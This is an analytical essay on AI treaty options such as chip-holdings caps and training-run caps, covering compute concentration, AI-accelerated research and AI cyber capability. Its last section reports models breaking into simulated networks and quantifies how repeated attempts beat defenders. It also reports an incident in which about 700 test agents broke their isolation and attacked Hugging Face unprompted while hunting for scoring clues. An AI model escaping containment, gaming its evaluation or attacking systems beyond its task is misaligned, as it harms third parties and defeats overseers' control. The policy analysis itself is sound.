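Trump was answering a proposal to slow down AI capabilities, but his reason applies even more strongly to a cap on chip holdings. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, the United States is ahead of China on capital and computing power, while China is ahead on open-source models, power generation and the use of AI in industry and government. A holdings cap would limit one of the United States' two main advantages.

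The US government is willing to limit other countries' access to computing power. Days before the summit, the Commerce Department issued a rule on exports of advanced chips to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese companies could not rent American-designed chips there. The Los Angeles Times article *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) describes the rule as a limit on China's ability to train its best models, but the rule would also restrict rented inference. Other governments also treat computing power as a national asset. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) cites several national plans, including Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy.

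States might also cheat on a limit. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Amodei himself concedes the United States and China may not be able to agree on a limit that each can verify. Export controls provide some evidence of how badly a limit on chips can fail. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total. At the example state's ratio of 20 copies per H100-equivalent, the median number of smuggled chips could run about 13 million copies of a model.

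A treaty should leak less than export controls, because China never agreed to the controls, whereas a treaty member would have agreed to let inspectors in. The fear is still reasonable if hidden fleets can grow. Suppose a state hides chips worth 5% of its allowance and triples them every year, as the world did in 2025. After three years, its hidden fleet would be larger than its declared one. That growth would require a secret supply of new chips on an industrial scale, which inspectors at the factories are there to prevent.

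An honest state that discovered the cheating could leave the agreement and buy more chips. Epoch AI assumes a lag of one or two quarters between a chip's sale and its use in a data centre, so the state could start to catch up within months, though chip production would limit its pace. It could close a small lead in chips unless that lead gave the cheater an advantage that kept growing.

### Why twice the chips might give more than twice the output

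In Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* (March 2025), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu explain how such an advantage could arise. A country has to educate each engineer separately, but a developer can train a model once and run any number of copies. A given training run also takes up a smaller share of a larger fleet's time. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes the example state's whole fleet 29 days. A state with a million chips could do the same run in three days, or spend 29 days on one ten times larger.

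Their formula uses T for the computation spent on training and I for the computation spent on inference, and it needs two assumptions. The first is that doubling inference with the same model doubles output, because twice as many copies are working. The second is that a developer who uses x times less training can get the same output with x^c times more inference. The exponent c is the exchange rate that Ruiloba Portilla tried to measure, and his token counts imply about 1.2. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at around 1, with substantial uncertainty.

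Now shrink the training run to a single unit of computation, which means setting x equal to T. By the second assumption, output stays the same if inference rises to I × T^c. By the first, output is proportional to inference. So:

output ∝ I × T^c

A state that doubles its chips can double both its training compute (T) and its inference compute (I), which raises its output by a factor of 2^(1+c), or 4 if c is 1. In the paper's worked example, a developer starts with 10^26 FLOP each for training and inference. Doubling either one doubles the output, and doubling both quadruples it with twice the total computation.

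Erdil and Besiroglu then imagine an economy in which AI systems make chips, the chips never wear out, and all output goes into making more of them. Half of the chips train models and half run them, and c is 1. If the stock of chips starts growing at 50% a year, it becomes infinite in the model after about 3.1 years. The assumptions break down at that point, but until then growth keeps speeding up, and a state that starts with more chips pulls further ahead.

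A run cap would remove the part of this mechanism that makes growth speed up. If T can't rise, output is proportional to I alone, so a state with twice as many chips gets twice the output. In the same imaginary economy, with T frozen at its starting value, the stock of chips would grow to 4.8 times its original size in 3.1 years, or 23 times if the state also moved its training chips to inference. That is still very fast growth, but two states growing at the same rate would keep the same ratio between them. This holds only if algorithms don't improve, since better methods improve models without more training FLOP.

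The paper also describes limits to its argument. Developers can trade training for inference over only a few orders of magnitude, and for any task, more training adds little beyond a certain run size. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) cites similar warnings about diminishing returns to scaling. The simple formula also ignores prices, which would fall as AI output became plentiful. Besiroglu himself is sceptical of sudden change. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that calling AI progress an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because much more than raw power was changing.

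### Who has the computing power

If chips do give a growing advantage, the United States is best placed to benefit. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country.

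Ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone has about 25%. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or those they rent abroad.

China will struggle to close the gap with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than the example state's fleet. The largest American data centre has about fourteen times as much computing power as the Huawei site.

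Only a few companies use chips on the largest scale. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for its own use, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) attributes the dominance of a handful of firms to the very high cost of training.

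This concentration could increase. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power between them, and their computing power grows a third faster than the total. Their combined share reaches 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five.

The state that hosts the firms benefits less from increasing returns when they compete, because each firm uses its own chips to train its own model. With c at 1, five firms that split a fleet evenly and train separate models produce a fifth of what they would if they pooled their chips. A government that wanted the full advantage would have to merge the firms or make them share their models.

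### From capacity to output

The formula also assumes that what the copies produce is immediately useful. Software is the best place to test this assumption, because AI has spread quickly there and researchers can see both the code and the finished product.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With autocomplete tools, developers made 40% more commits (saved changes to code). The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Releases of finished software rose by only about 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but app use did not increase.

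Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks, because people still have to do some of the steps between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, where zero means neither can replace the other and higher values mean replacement is easier.

A lead in chips gives a much smaller advantage in output when AI can't easily replace human effort. Suppose two states have equal workforces and the same model, but one runs 7.2 times as many copies, the ratio between the American and Chinese shares of computing power. If AI and human effort have equal weight in production and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.25, the state with more copies produces only about 26% more, and even an unlimited number of copies would hardly raise that figure.

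| Assumption | Output advantage from 7.2 times as many chips |
|---|---|
| Increasing returns (c = 1), all chips pooled | about 52 times |
| The same, with the larger fleet split among five competing firms | about 10 times |
| Run cap in force, output proportional to inference | 7.2 times |
| Fixed model, AI replaces people fairly easily (elasticity of 2) | 3.4 times |
| Fixed model, human bottlenecks as in software (elasticity of 0.25) | 1.26 times |

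The elasticity matters more here than the number of chips, and it may not stay at 0.25. Agents that could also test, review and release software would remove some of the bottlenecks, but they hadn't done so by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Publications* page summarises a November test in which six models, including the two that led Epoch's capability index, attempted real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

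*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in *Science*, found an even smaller effect. It estimates that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States, and that this raised developers' quarterly output, measured in online code contributions, by 3.6%. It also found that the American lead in using these tools was shrinking.

Countries can also use a lot of AI without hosting many chips. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) found that Singapore's use of Anthropic's AI was 4.6 times what its population would predict, and Canada's was 2.9 times. Some of the value of American inference therefore goes to customers abroad, which narrows the gap in output between the host country and its customers. But the report warns that if productivity grows more in countries with high adoption, poorer countries could stop catching up with rich ones.

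### What would count as dominance

There is no agreed threshold for economic dominance. Going by the worry itself, a state is dominant when all other states acting together can no longer penalize it enough to make it keep an agreement. If economic size is a rough guide to this, a state becomes dominant when it produces more than the rest of the world combined.

A state with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, would have to triple its size relative to everyone else to reach half. If its economy grew 2% a year faster than the rest, that would take about 55 years. At 10% faster it would take between 11 and 12 years, and at 30% about four. An ordinary productivity boom is therefore too slow to concern treaty negotiators. To dominate within a decade, the state would have to sustain growth for years at a pace far beyond what any large economy has managed, without rivals copying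 it.

The cost of chips is a further obstacle. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers have absorbed the spare capacity, continued fourfold growth in their computing power would require that spending to more than double every year. This would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the economy a great deal. Rivals should therefore be able to see a state's growth accelerating for some time before it became dominant.

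There are few models of unequal computing power between states. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), which simulates the United States and China, finds that the United States keeps a steady lead while AI is a tool that people use. Once AI produces things independently, growth depends mainly on how many AI agents a country has and how capable they are, and China has strong potential on both counts in the simulation. The chip figures make China's potential for large numbers of agents hard to believe, unless it gets many more foreign chips or its agents need much less computation.

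*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) comes closest to describing dominance. In its worst case, AI that can do all human work lets science, capital and political power concentrate in a few technologically sovereign regions, which no longer need labour or resources from elsewhere. The paper considers a milder outcome more plausible, in which today's inequalities deepen without a clear break. Poorer states could still lose a great deal. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites a warning by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz that AI may undo development strategies based on cheap labour.

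### Caps, taxes and trade

A cap on training runs would do more to limit economic dominance than its critics might expect, because it removes the increasing returns to training. States would still have an advantage in proportion to their chips, so a state with seven times as many chips as a rival could run seven times as many copies of a permitted model.

A holdings cap would address that advantage directly, but its effect would depend on how negotiators divided the total. An equal cap at China's present level would require the United States to switch off about 86% of its chips. Freezing each state's holdings would keep the ratio at about seven to one and give China little reason to sign. An equal cap far above both countries' current holdings would be easier to accept, but it would have no effect until the United States reached it.

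Taxes would share the gains without reducing the number of copies. A tax of $1 per million tokens on the example state's 260 trillion tokens a month would raise $260 million a month. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of token taxes, distinguishes a "Compute North", whose governments have authority over the chips, from a "Compute South" that has to rent them. But the northern governments can set the tax rates, so a state on its way to dominance would tax itself and keep the money.

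Other states could tax tokens at the point of sale, as many do with imported services. That would give them a share of what their residents bought, but not of the inference that the leading state used at home. Windfall clauses, in which a company promises in advance to share exceptionally large profits, have a similar limit because they bind the company and not its government. Binding the government would require a treaty, and the state would have to keep honouring it once it was rich enough to refuse.

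Trade policy works as long as the leading state needs something from the others. Even the United States currently can't expand its fleet of AI chips without the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. American AI companies also earn revenue from customers abroad, which helps pay for new chips. The sanctions that Leahy and Alfour suggest for countries that automate too much of their economy would rely on this dependence.

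Sanctions would lose leverage as the leading state learned to make its own chips and replaced foreign goods and workers. Sanctions that began only when it produced half of the world's output would probably come too late. An agreement could set the trigger much lower and tie it to growth, for example by imposing sanctions after one economy had grown 10% a year faster than the rest for several years. Governments already publish growth figures, although a state that expected sanctions would have a reason to understate them.

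## Whether more copies speed up AI research

A cap on training runs keeps a lead in chips from compounding only if algorithms don't improve, and research done by copies of permitted models could improve them. If the copies a state may legally run find better ways to train models, every legal run produces a stronger model, and a cap set in FLOP prevents less each year.

Some people expect more copies to speed up AI research enormously. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of Forethought imagines AI systems that do research as well as a top human scientist. A company could run thousands or millions of copies of such a system, while perhaps only "double digits" of people drive the biggest innovations today. Situational Awareness' older essay *From AGI to Superintelligence* predicts that hundreds of millions of such AIs would compress a decade of algorithmic progress,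 at least five orders of magnitude, into a year or less.

Scher and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which would already weaken a cap about tenfold in two years. The dispute is about how much running more copies would shorten that time.

### Labour and experiments

Research on AI needs people or copies to think of ideas and write code, and it needs chips to test the ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

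speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computation for research^0.45

If the present speed of algorithmic progress is defined as 1, algorithms become three times as efficient in a year at speed 1 and nine times as efficient at speed 2. If copies supply all the labour and a state runs ten times as many copies while its experiments stay the same, the speed rises to 10^0.55, or about 3.5.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiments. The same measure was 0.25 for AI and human effort in software. A more general formula allows other values, with labour and experiments both measured relative to their starting amounts:

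speed = (½ × labour^r + ½ × experiments^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

With an elasticity of 2, copies can largely make up for missing experiments, for example by reasoning about which ideas will work, and ten times the labour makes research 4.3 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.25, the copies mostly wait for results, and ten times the labour makes research only 1.26 times as fast. A million times the labour would still make it only 1.26 times as fast.

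But the extra copies use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Suppose the example state uses 5,000 of its 100,000 H100-equivalents to run 100,000 copies and the other 95,000 for experiments. Running ten times as many copies would take 50,000 H100-equivalents, leaving 50,000 for experiments, about half as many as before.

| Elasticity between labour and experiments | Speed with ten times the copies, same experiments | Speed if the copies take chips from experiments | Time to a tenfold gain in algorithms, in that case |
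|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (they substitute well) | 4.3 | 3.8 | 7 months |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 3.5 | 2.7 | 9 months |
| 0.25 (experiments are the bottleneck) | 1.26 | 0.66 | 38 months |

In the last row, the state slows its own research by a third. It would do best to double its copies and stop there, which would speed research up by 15%.

These cases overstate how much the copies help. Labour rises tenfold only if copies can do every part of the work, and people still do some of it. The calculation also ignores that ideas tend to become harder to find as a field advances.

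### How much experiments hold research back

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from leading AI companies' spending on staff and computation. In one version of their analysis, the two were substitutes. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier training runs, they were complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the findings inconclusive. As a cheap way to learn more, they suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

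In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for Forethought, Davidson argues that estimates from other industries exaggerate the compute bottleneck because they describe the effect of adding more workers of the same kind. Better AI researchers could also choose more informative experiments, run them at a smaller scale and make fewer mistakes that waste chips. He thinks a shortage of computation would slow progress mainly in the later stages. This is plausible, but it depends on copies having good judgement about research, which current systems seem to lack.

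A run cap would itself probably loosen the bottleneck on experiments. Experiments are scarce partly because frontier runs keep growing, so a test at realistic scale takes more and more compute. Half of the example fleet couldn't finish one run of 10^27 FLOP in a year, but it could finish about 630 runs at a cap of 10^24. MIRI's draft requires approval above 10^22 FLOP, which would slow larger tests, but the same half of the fleet could do 63,000 runs a year just below that size without approval.

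### What agents do inside the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours in total than people. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

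People still steer most of the harder work. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the company also had many more chips by then, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the agents.

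In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam draws a sceptical conclusion from the same data. He notes that OpenAI's models finished only 86% of tasks without help even when the tasks would take a person less than fifteen minutes. They completed tasks of about fifteen minutes unaided 80% of the time, and this task length was no longer in July than over the first seven months of the year. On METR's benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached about three hours at the same success rate. Naam infers that real research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest.

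That comparison may be too harsh. A researcher may interrupt an agent to change direction, and the agent might have finished if left alone. OpenAI also reports that success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty when it counted assisted tasks. But a state that wanted copies to replace researchers would need the unassisted success rate to improve, because it would have few skilled people to supervise 2 million copies.

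Anthropic reports a larger role for AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were running at once on its main platform. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, and people supervise the work that Claude leads. Naam notes that the company's graph shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of tasks but completing none autonomously.

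Thirty thousand agents is a small number compared with the example fleet. At 20 copies per H100-equivalent, they would need 1,500 chips. Anthropic's models are probably larger than the example model and its agents use long contexts, but even at one copy per chip they would need only 30,000 chips. To make research on this scale impossible, a cap on chip holdings would have to be far lower than any large state is likely to accept.

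Agents do much better at rerunning research than at producing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports on CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded on roughly 20% of the tasks in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, though the original authors were well placed to judge the results.

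Human judgement can limit the pace of research even when experiments don't. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code.

### Whether progress has sped up

The best evidence on the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, a small METR team interviewed about fifteen people and examined employee surveys, benchmark results for released and unreleased models, and figures on training computation and staffing.

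The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

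Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central claim. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details could show others how to go faster.

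Anthropic had been more cautious weeks earlier. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report published with the model in September, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, says the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that adding internal models raised later estimates to about 1.9. Anthropic's and METR's findings are closer than they sound, because a central estimate of 1.9 is just under a doubling and METR saw newer models.

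It is also disputed whether the speed-up is large enough to count as a warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Tadepalli disputes METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy more chips for them, and he attributes much of the acceleration to those extra chips. In Greenblatt's formula, labour accounts for 55% of the gain if labour and research computation grow in step. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is under half. The company's research speeds up whichever estimate is right, but a state that ran more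 copies without adding chips for experiments would see a smaller acceleration.

Employees' own impressions are a poor guide to the speedup. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about twelve times as productive, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from the company and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because such surveys are hard to calibrate. If labour had risen twelvefold, Greenblatt's formula would predict a speed of 3.9. The measured speed was 1.9, which could mean that people exaggerate or that experiments hold research back. With an elasticity of 0.5, twelve times the labour would give a speed of about 1.85, close to the measured one, but the survey describes the newest model and the benchmark trend covers a whole year.

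### Whether the loop can sustain itself

If the gains from faster research fade, the problem is limited. It is more serious for a run cap if better algorithms produce better models, which find still better algorithms, without any increase in training computation. Cunningham and colleagues consider almost the same case. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with training computation and human labour held fixed, and a run cap would hold training computation fixed.

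Their calculation starts with a 1% improvement in algorithmic efficiency. A regression on Epoch AI's data implies that models built with the improved algorithms gain 0.065 ECI points. Research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled annually in recent years, so 1% more research effort has produced about 1% more efficiency. The feedback loop therefore sustains itself if the 0.065-point gain raises research effort by more than 1%, or about 15% per point.

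Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point has actually raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, engineers reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

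The threshold is as uncertain as the measurement. They assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, but also list an estimate of tenfold for all parts of model development. If the tenfold figure is used with the same growth in inputs, 1% more effort would yield about 2.1% more efficiency, and the threshold would drop to about 7%, which 9% would exceed. OpenAI's report that coding inference grew 100-fold as a share of its research computation in six months points to a higher threshold, since it means research effort has grown faster than they assumed. They also expect the 9% to rise as models improve.

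Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply it would have to be less than twice as strong. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises further arguments for diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, and conclude that ideas are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel answers that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at arithmetic to solving famous problems in about three years.

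Gains could also be short-lived. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. If two steps each use half of the computation for training and copies nearly eliminate the computation for one of them, the total falls by only about half. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a similar limit for data. AI can generate and check its own training material in mathematics and coding, but checking is much harder in work without clear answers.

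The evidence at the end of 2026 supports a substantial speed-up in AI research with people in charge, but not a runaway feedback loop under a fixed cap. That evidence comes from companies that were also using more chips every year, and from models that METR expects to keep improving.

### What a run cap does to the loop

A better training algorithm has no effect until someone trains a model with it. Under a run cap, that model can use no more than the permitted FLOP, so the cap slows the step from discovery to use. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models how much of each gain survives the development process and how long it takes to return as better research. This delay is one of the quantities that set the speed of the self-improvement loop in its model. Requiring inspectors to approve each large run would lengthen the delay.

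The cap also delays the point at which new models can improve the research, because stronger old models already exist. A state would do its research with the best model that predates the agreement, perhaps one trained with 10^26 FLOP. A new model limited to 10^24 FLOP would need algorithms a hundred times as efficient to match it. At the present pace of algorithmic progress, that would take more than four years. If the state moved half its chips to running copies, it would take about 19 months by Greenblatt's formula, or over six years if experiments were the bottleneck. Until then, the copies doing the research would be no better than they were on the first day.

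Algorithmic progress might also be slower at the scale the cap allows. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that pre-training efficiency improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. At those rates, efficiency would improve about 8-fold over five years at small scale and 98-fold at frontier scale. In the extreme case, better algorithms would raise capability only until the size of the run became the limit.

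Researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their employers wanted large runs. Under a cap, every state would fund methods that suit small runs. The historical rate of progress at small scale would then underestimate future progress, and nobody knows by how much.

The larger gap in the cap is that some discoveries need no new training run. Copies could find ways to make an old model answer faster, reason better or work in more effective teams. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work like improving inference and getting better performance from existing models, because checking the results takes few resources. New model architectures take more resources to test. A cap on training runs therefore doesn't limit some of the research that copies are best at.

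A cap on training runs would neither free nor remove much research computation. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research computation went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, their share of the chips used for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. A state that had to give up its largest runs would presumably also move the chips to whatever research remained legal.

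### Limiting the research itself

States could respond by lowering the cap as algorithms improve. But if copies tripled the pace of improvement, the cap would have to fall tenfold every eight months to keep the same protection, and inspectors would first have to learn how good the secret algorithms were.

The research ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues targets the discovery directly, but to enforce it on copies, inspectors would need records of what the agents did. The ban would be hard to apply to improvements in inference, because any company that runs AI services tries to make them cheaper, and the same improvements let a state run more copies for research. Forbidding them would mean policing ordinary engineering in every data centre.

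Suppose instead that the state followed Dean and Larsen's allocation rule and cut research from 66% of its fleet to 20%. If copies did all the labour and the state cut the chips for copies and for experiments in the same proportion, research would run at about 30% of its former speed. If the error they expect left research with another 6% of the fleet, it would run at about 39%. This result doesn't depend on the elasticity, because in all the formulas above, halving both inputs halves the output.

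A holdings cap also works whether or not experiments are the bottleneck. If the state keeps its priorities, halving all its chips halves research by copies. A limit on copies alone might achieve very little if experiments were the bottleneck, and might even help a state that had too many copies. But to cut research as much as the allocation rule does, a holdings cap would have to switch off 70% of the state's chips, including those that serve customers, and a government could protect its research by cutting service to customers first.

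An allocation rule therefore still looks like the better tool for limiting research, with a run cap to delay the use of any discoveries made despite the rule. But a holdings cap is better against stockpiled discoveries. A state could comply with a run cap for years while its copies developed better algorithms, then leave the agreement and use them at full scale. At today's efficiency, the example fleet needs about 290 days for a run of 10^27 FLOP. With algorithms a hundred times more efficient, it could train an equally capable model in three days, and only a smaller fleet would give other states longer to react.

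## Whether more inference makes cyber operations more dangerous

More inference could make a state's cyber operations more dangerous, because the state could try the same target more often, attack more targets at once, or have more agents work together on one target. However, an attack on another country's computers may need only a few chips, whereas research can use almost any number.

### Trying the same target again

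The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished 3 of its 10 attempts in April 2026 and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished before. A later version of the same model finished 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

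If each attempt succeeds with chance p, whatever happened in the others, then over n attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.3, ten attempts give a 97% chance of getting in. At p = 0.6, four attempts do. A model that fails seven times out of ten is therefore still dangerous if nothing stops it from starting again. (Ten attempts are too few to measure p well. A result of 3 in 10 fits a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.)

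But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the formula can overstate the attacker's chances. If a model always breaks into 30% of networks and never into the rest, ten attempts on a randomly chosen network have the same 30% chance of success as one attempt.

AISI's hardest test so far looks more like this case. It simulates a better-protected network with no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* puts GPT-6.2 Astra's record at 12 out of 12. A state limited to Sol might gain nothing from a thousand more attempts, while one with GPT-6.2 Astra would rarely need more than one. Sol's true success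 rate may not be zero, since even twelve straight failures would be consistent with a rate of up to 22%.

Repeated attempts also help less when defenders notice them. Suppose defenders notice each failed attempt with chance d and then shut the attacker out for good. If q = (1 − p)(1 − d) is the chance that an attempt fails unnoticed, then

chance of success = p × (1 − q^n) ÷ (1 − q)

| Chance per attempt | Ten attempts, never noticed | Defenders notice 20% of failures | Defenders notice 50% of failures |
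|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| 30% | 97% | 68% | 46% |
| 60% | over 99.9% | 88% | 75% |

In the middle row with 50% detection, a thousand attempts would give the same 46% as ten. The attacker could launch all the attempts at once, before anyone reacts, but simultaneous attempts would be easier to notice.

AISI's 32-step network had no active defenders, and setting off alerts carried no penalty for the models. The hardened network had automated protection, but no person or AI responded to incidents. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The tests therefore provide much evidence about p but little about d.

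The security company Irregular tested evasion separately. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the models scored 52% and 51% respectively on evasion. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. AISI's network had no defenders, which may explain part of that difference.

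### Giving each attempt more computation

A state with spare chips could instead let each attempt run longer. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the number of tokens doubled. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At 50 million, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

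One long attempt can do things that many short ones can't. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished the 32-step network with a budget below 30 million tokens. A hundred attempts of 1 million tokens would therefore probably all fail, while one attempt of 100 million might succeed. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* offers the explanation that the number of tokens a model needs to solve a given task varies little between its successful runs, so an attempt that stops well short of that number has almost no chance.

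AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Raising the budget of frontier models from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the cyber tasks they could reliably complete from about 2 hours of expert work to about 14. On these tasks, more inference doesn't make up for a weak model and, if anything, widens the gap between weak and strong ones.

Estimates differ on how much long attempts cost. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026) put a single 100-million-token attempt by Mythos Preview at $12,500, which applies the model's output price of $125 per million tokens to every token. But most of an agent's tokens are text it rereads, which costs far less. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* estimated a few hundred dollars, and the bills for the hardened network support the lower figure. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run there used 73.1 million tokens, took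 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

### Seven hundred agents on one target

The best evidence on cooperation between agents comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran cyber tests on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to attack the company, and they were mostly looking for clues about how the test was scored.

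Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts and a record of more than 70,000 messages and files. They conclude that the group of agents reached milestones that even long-running single agents of similar ability probably would not have reached. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but gave the others information. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also attributes how far the group got to pooled work and computing power, and warns that others may soon use such groups deliberately.

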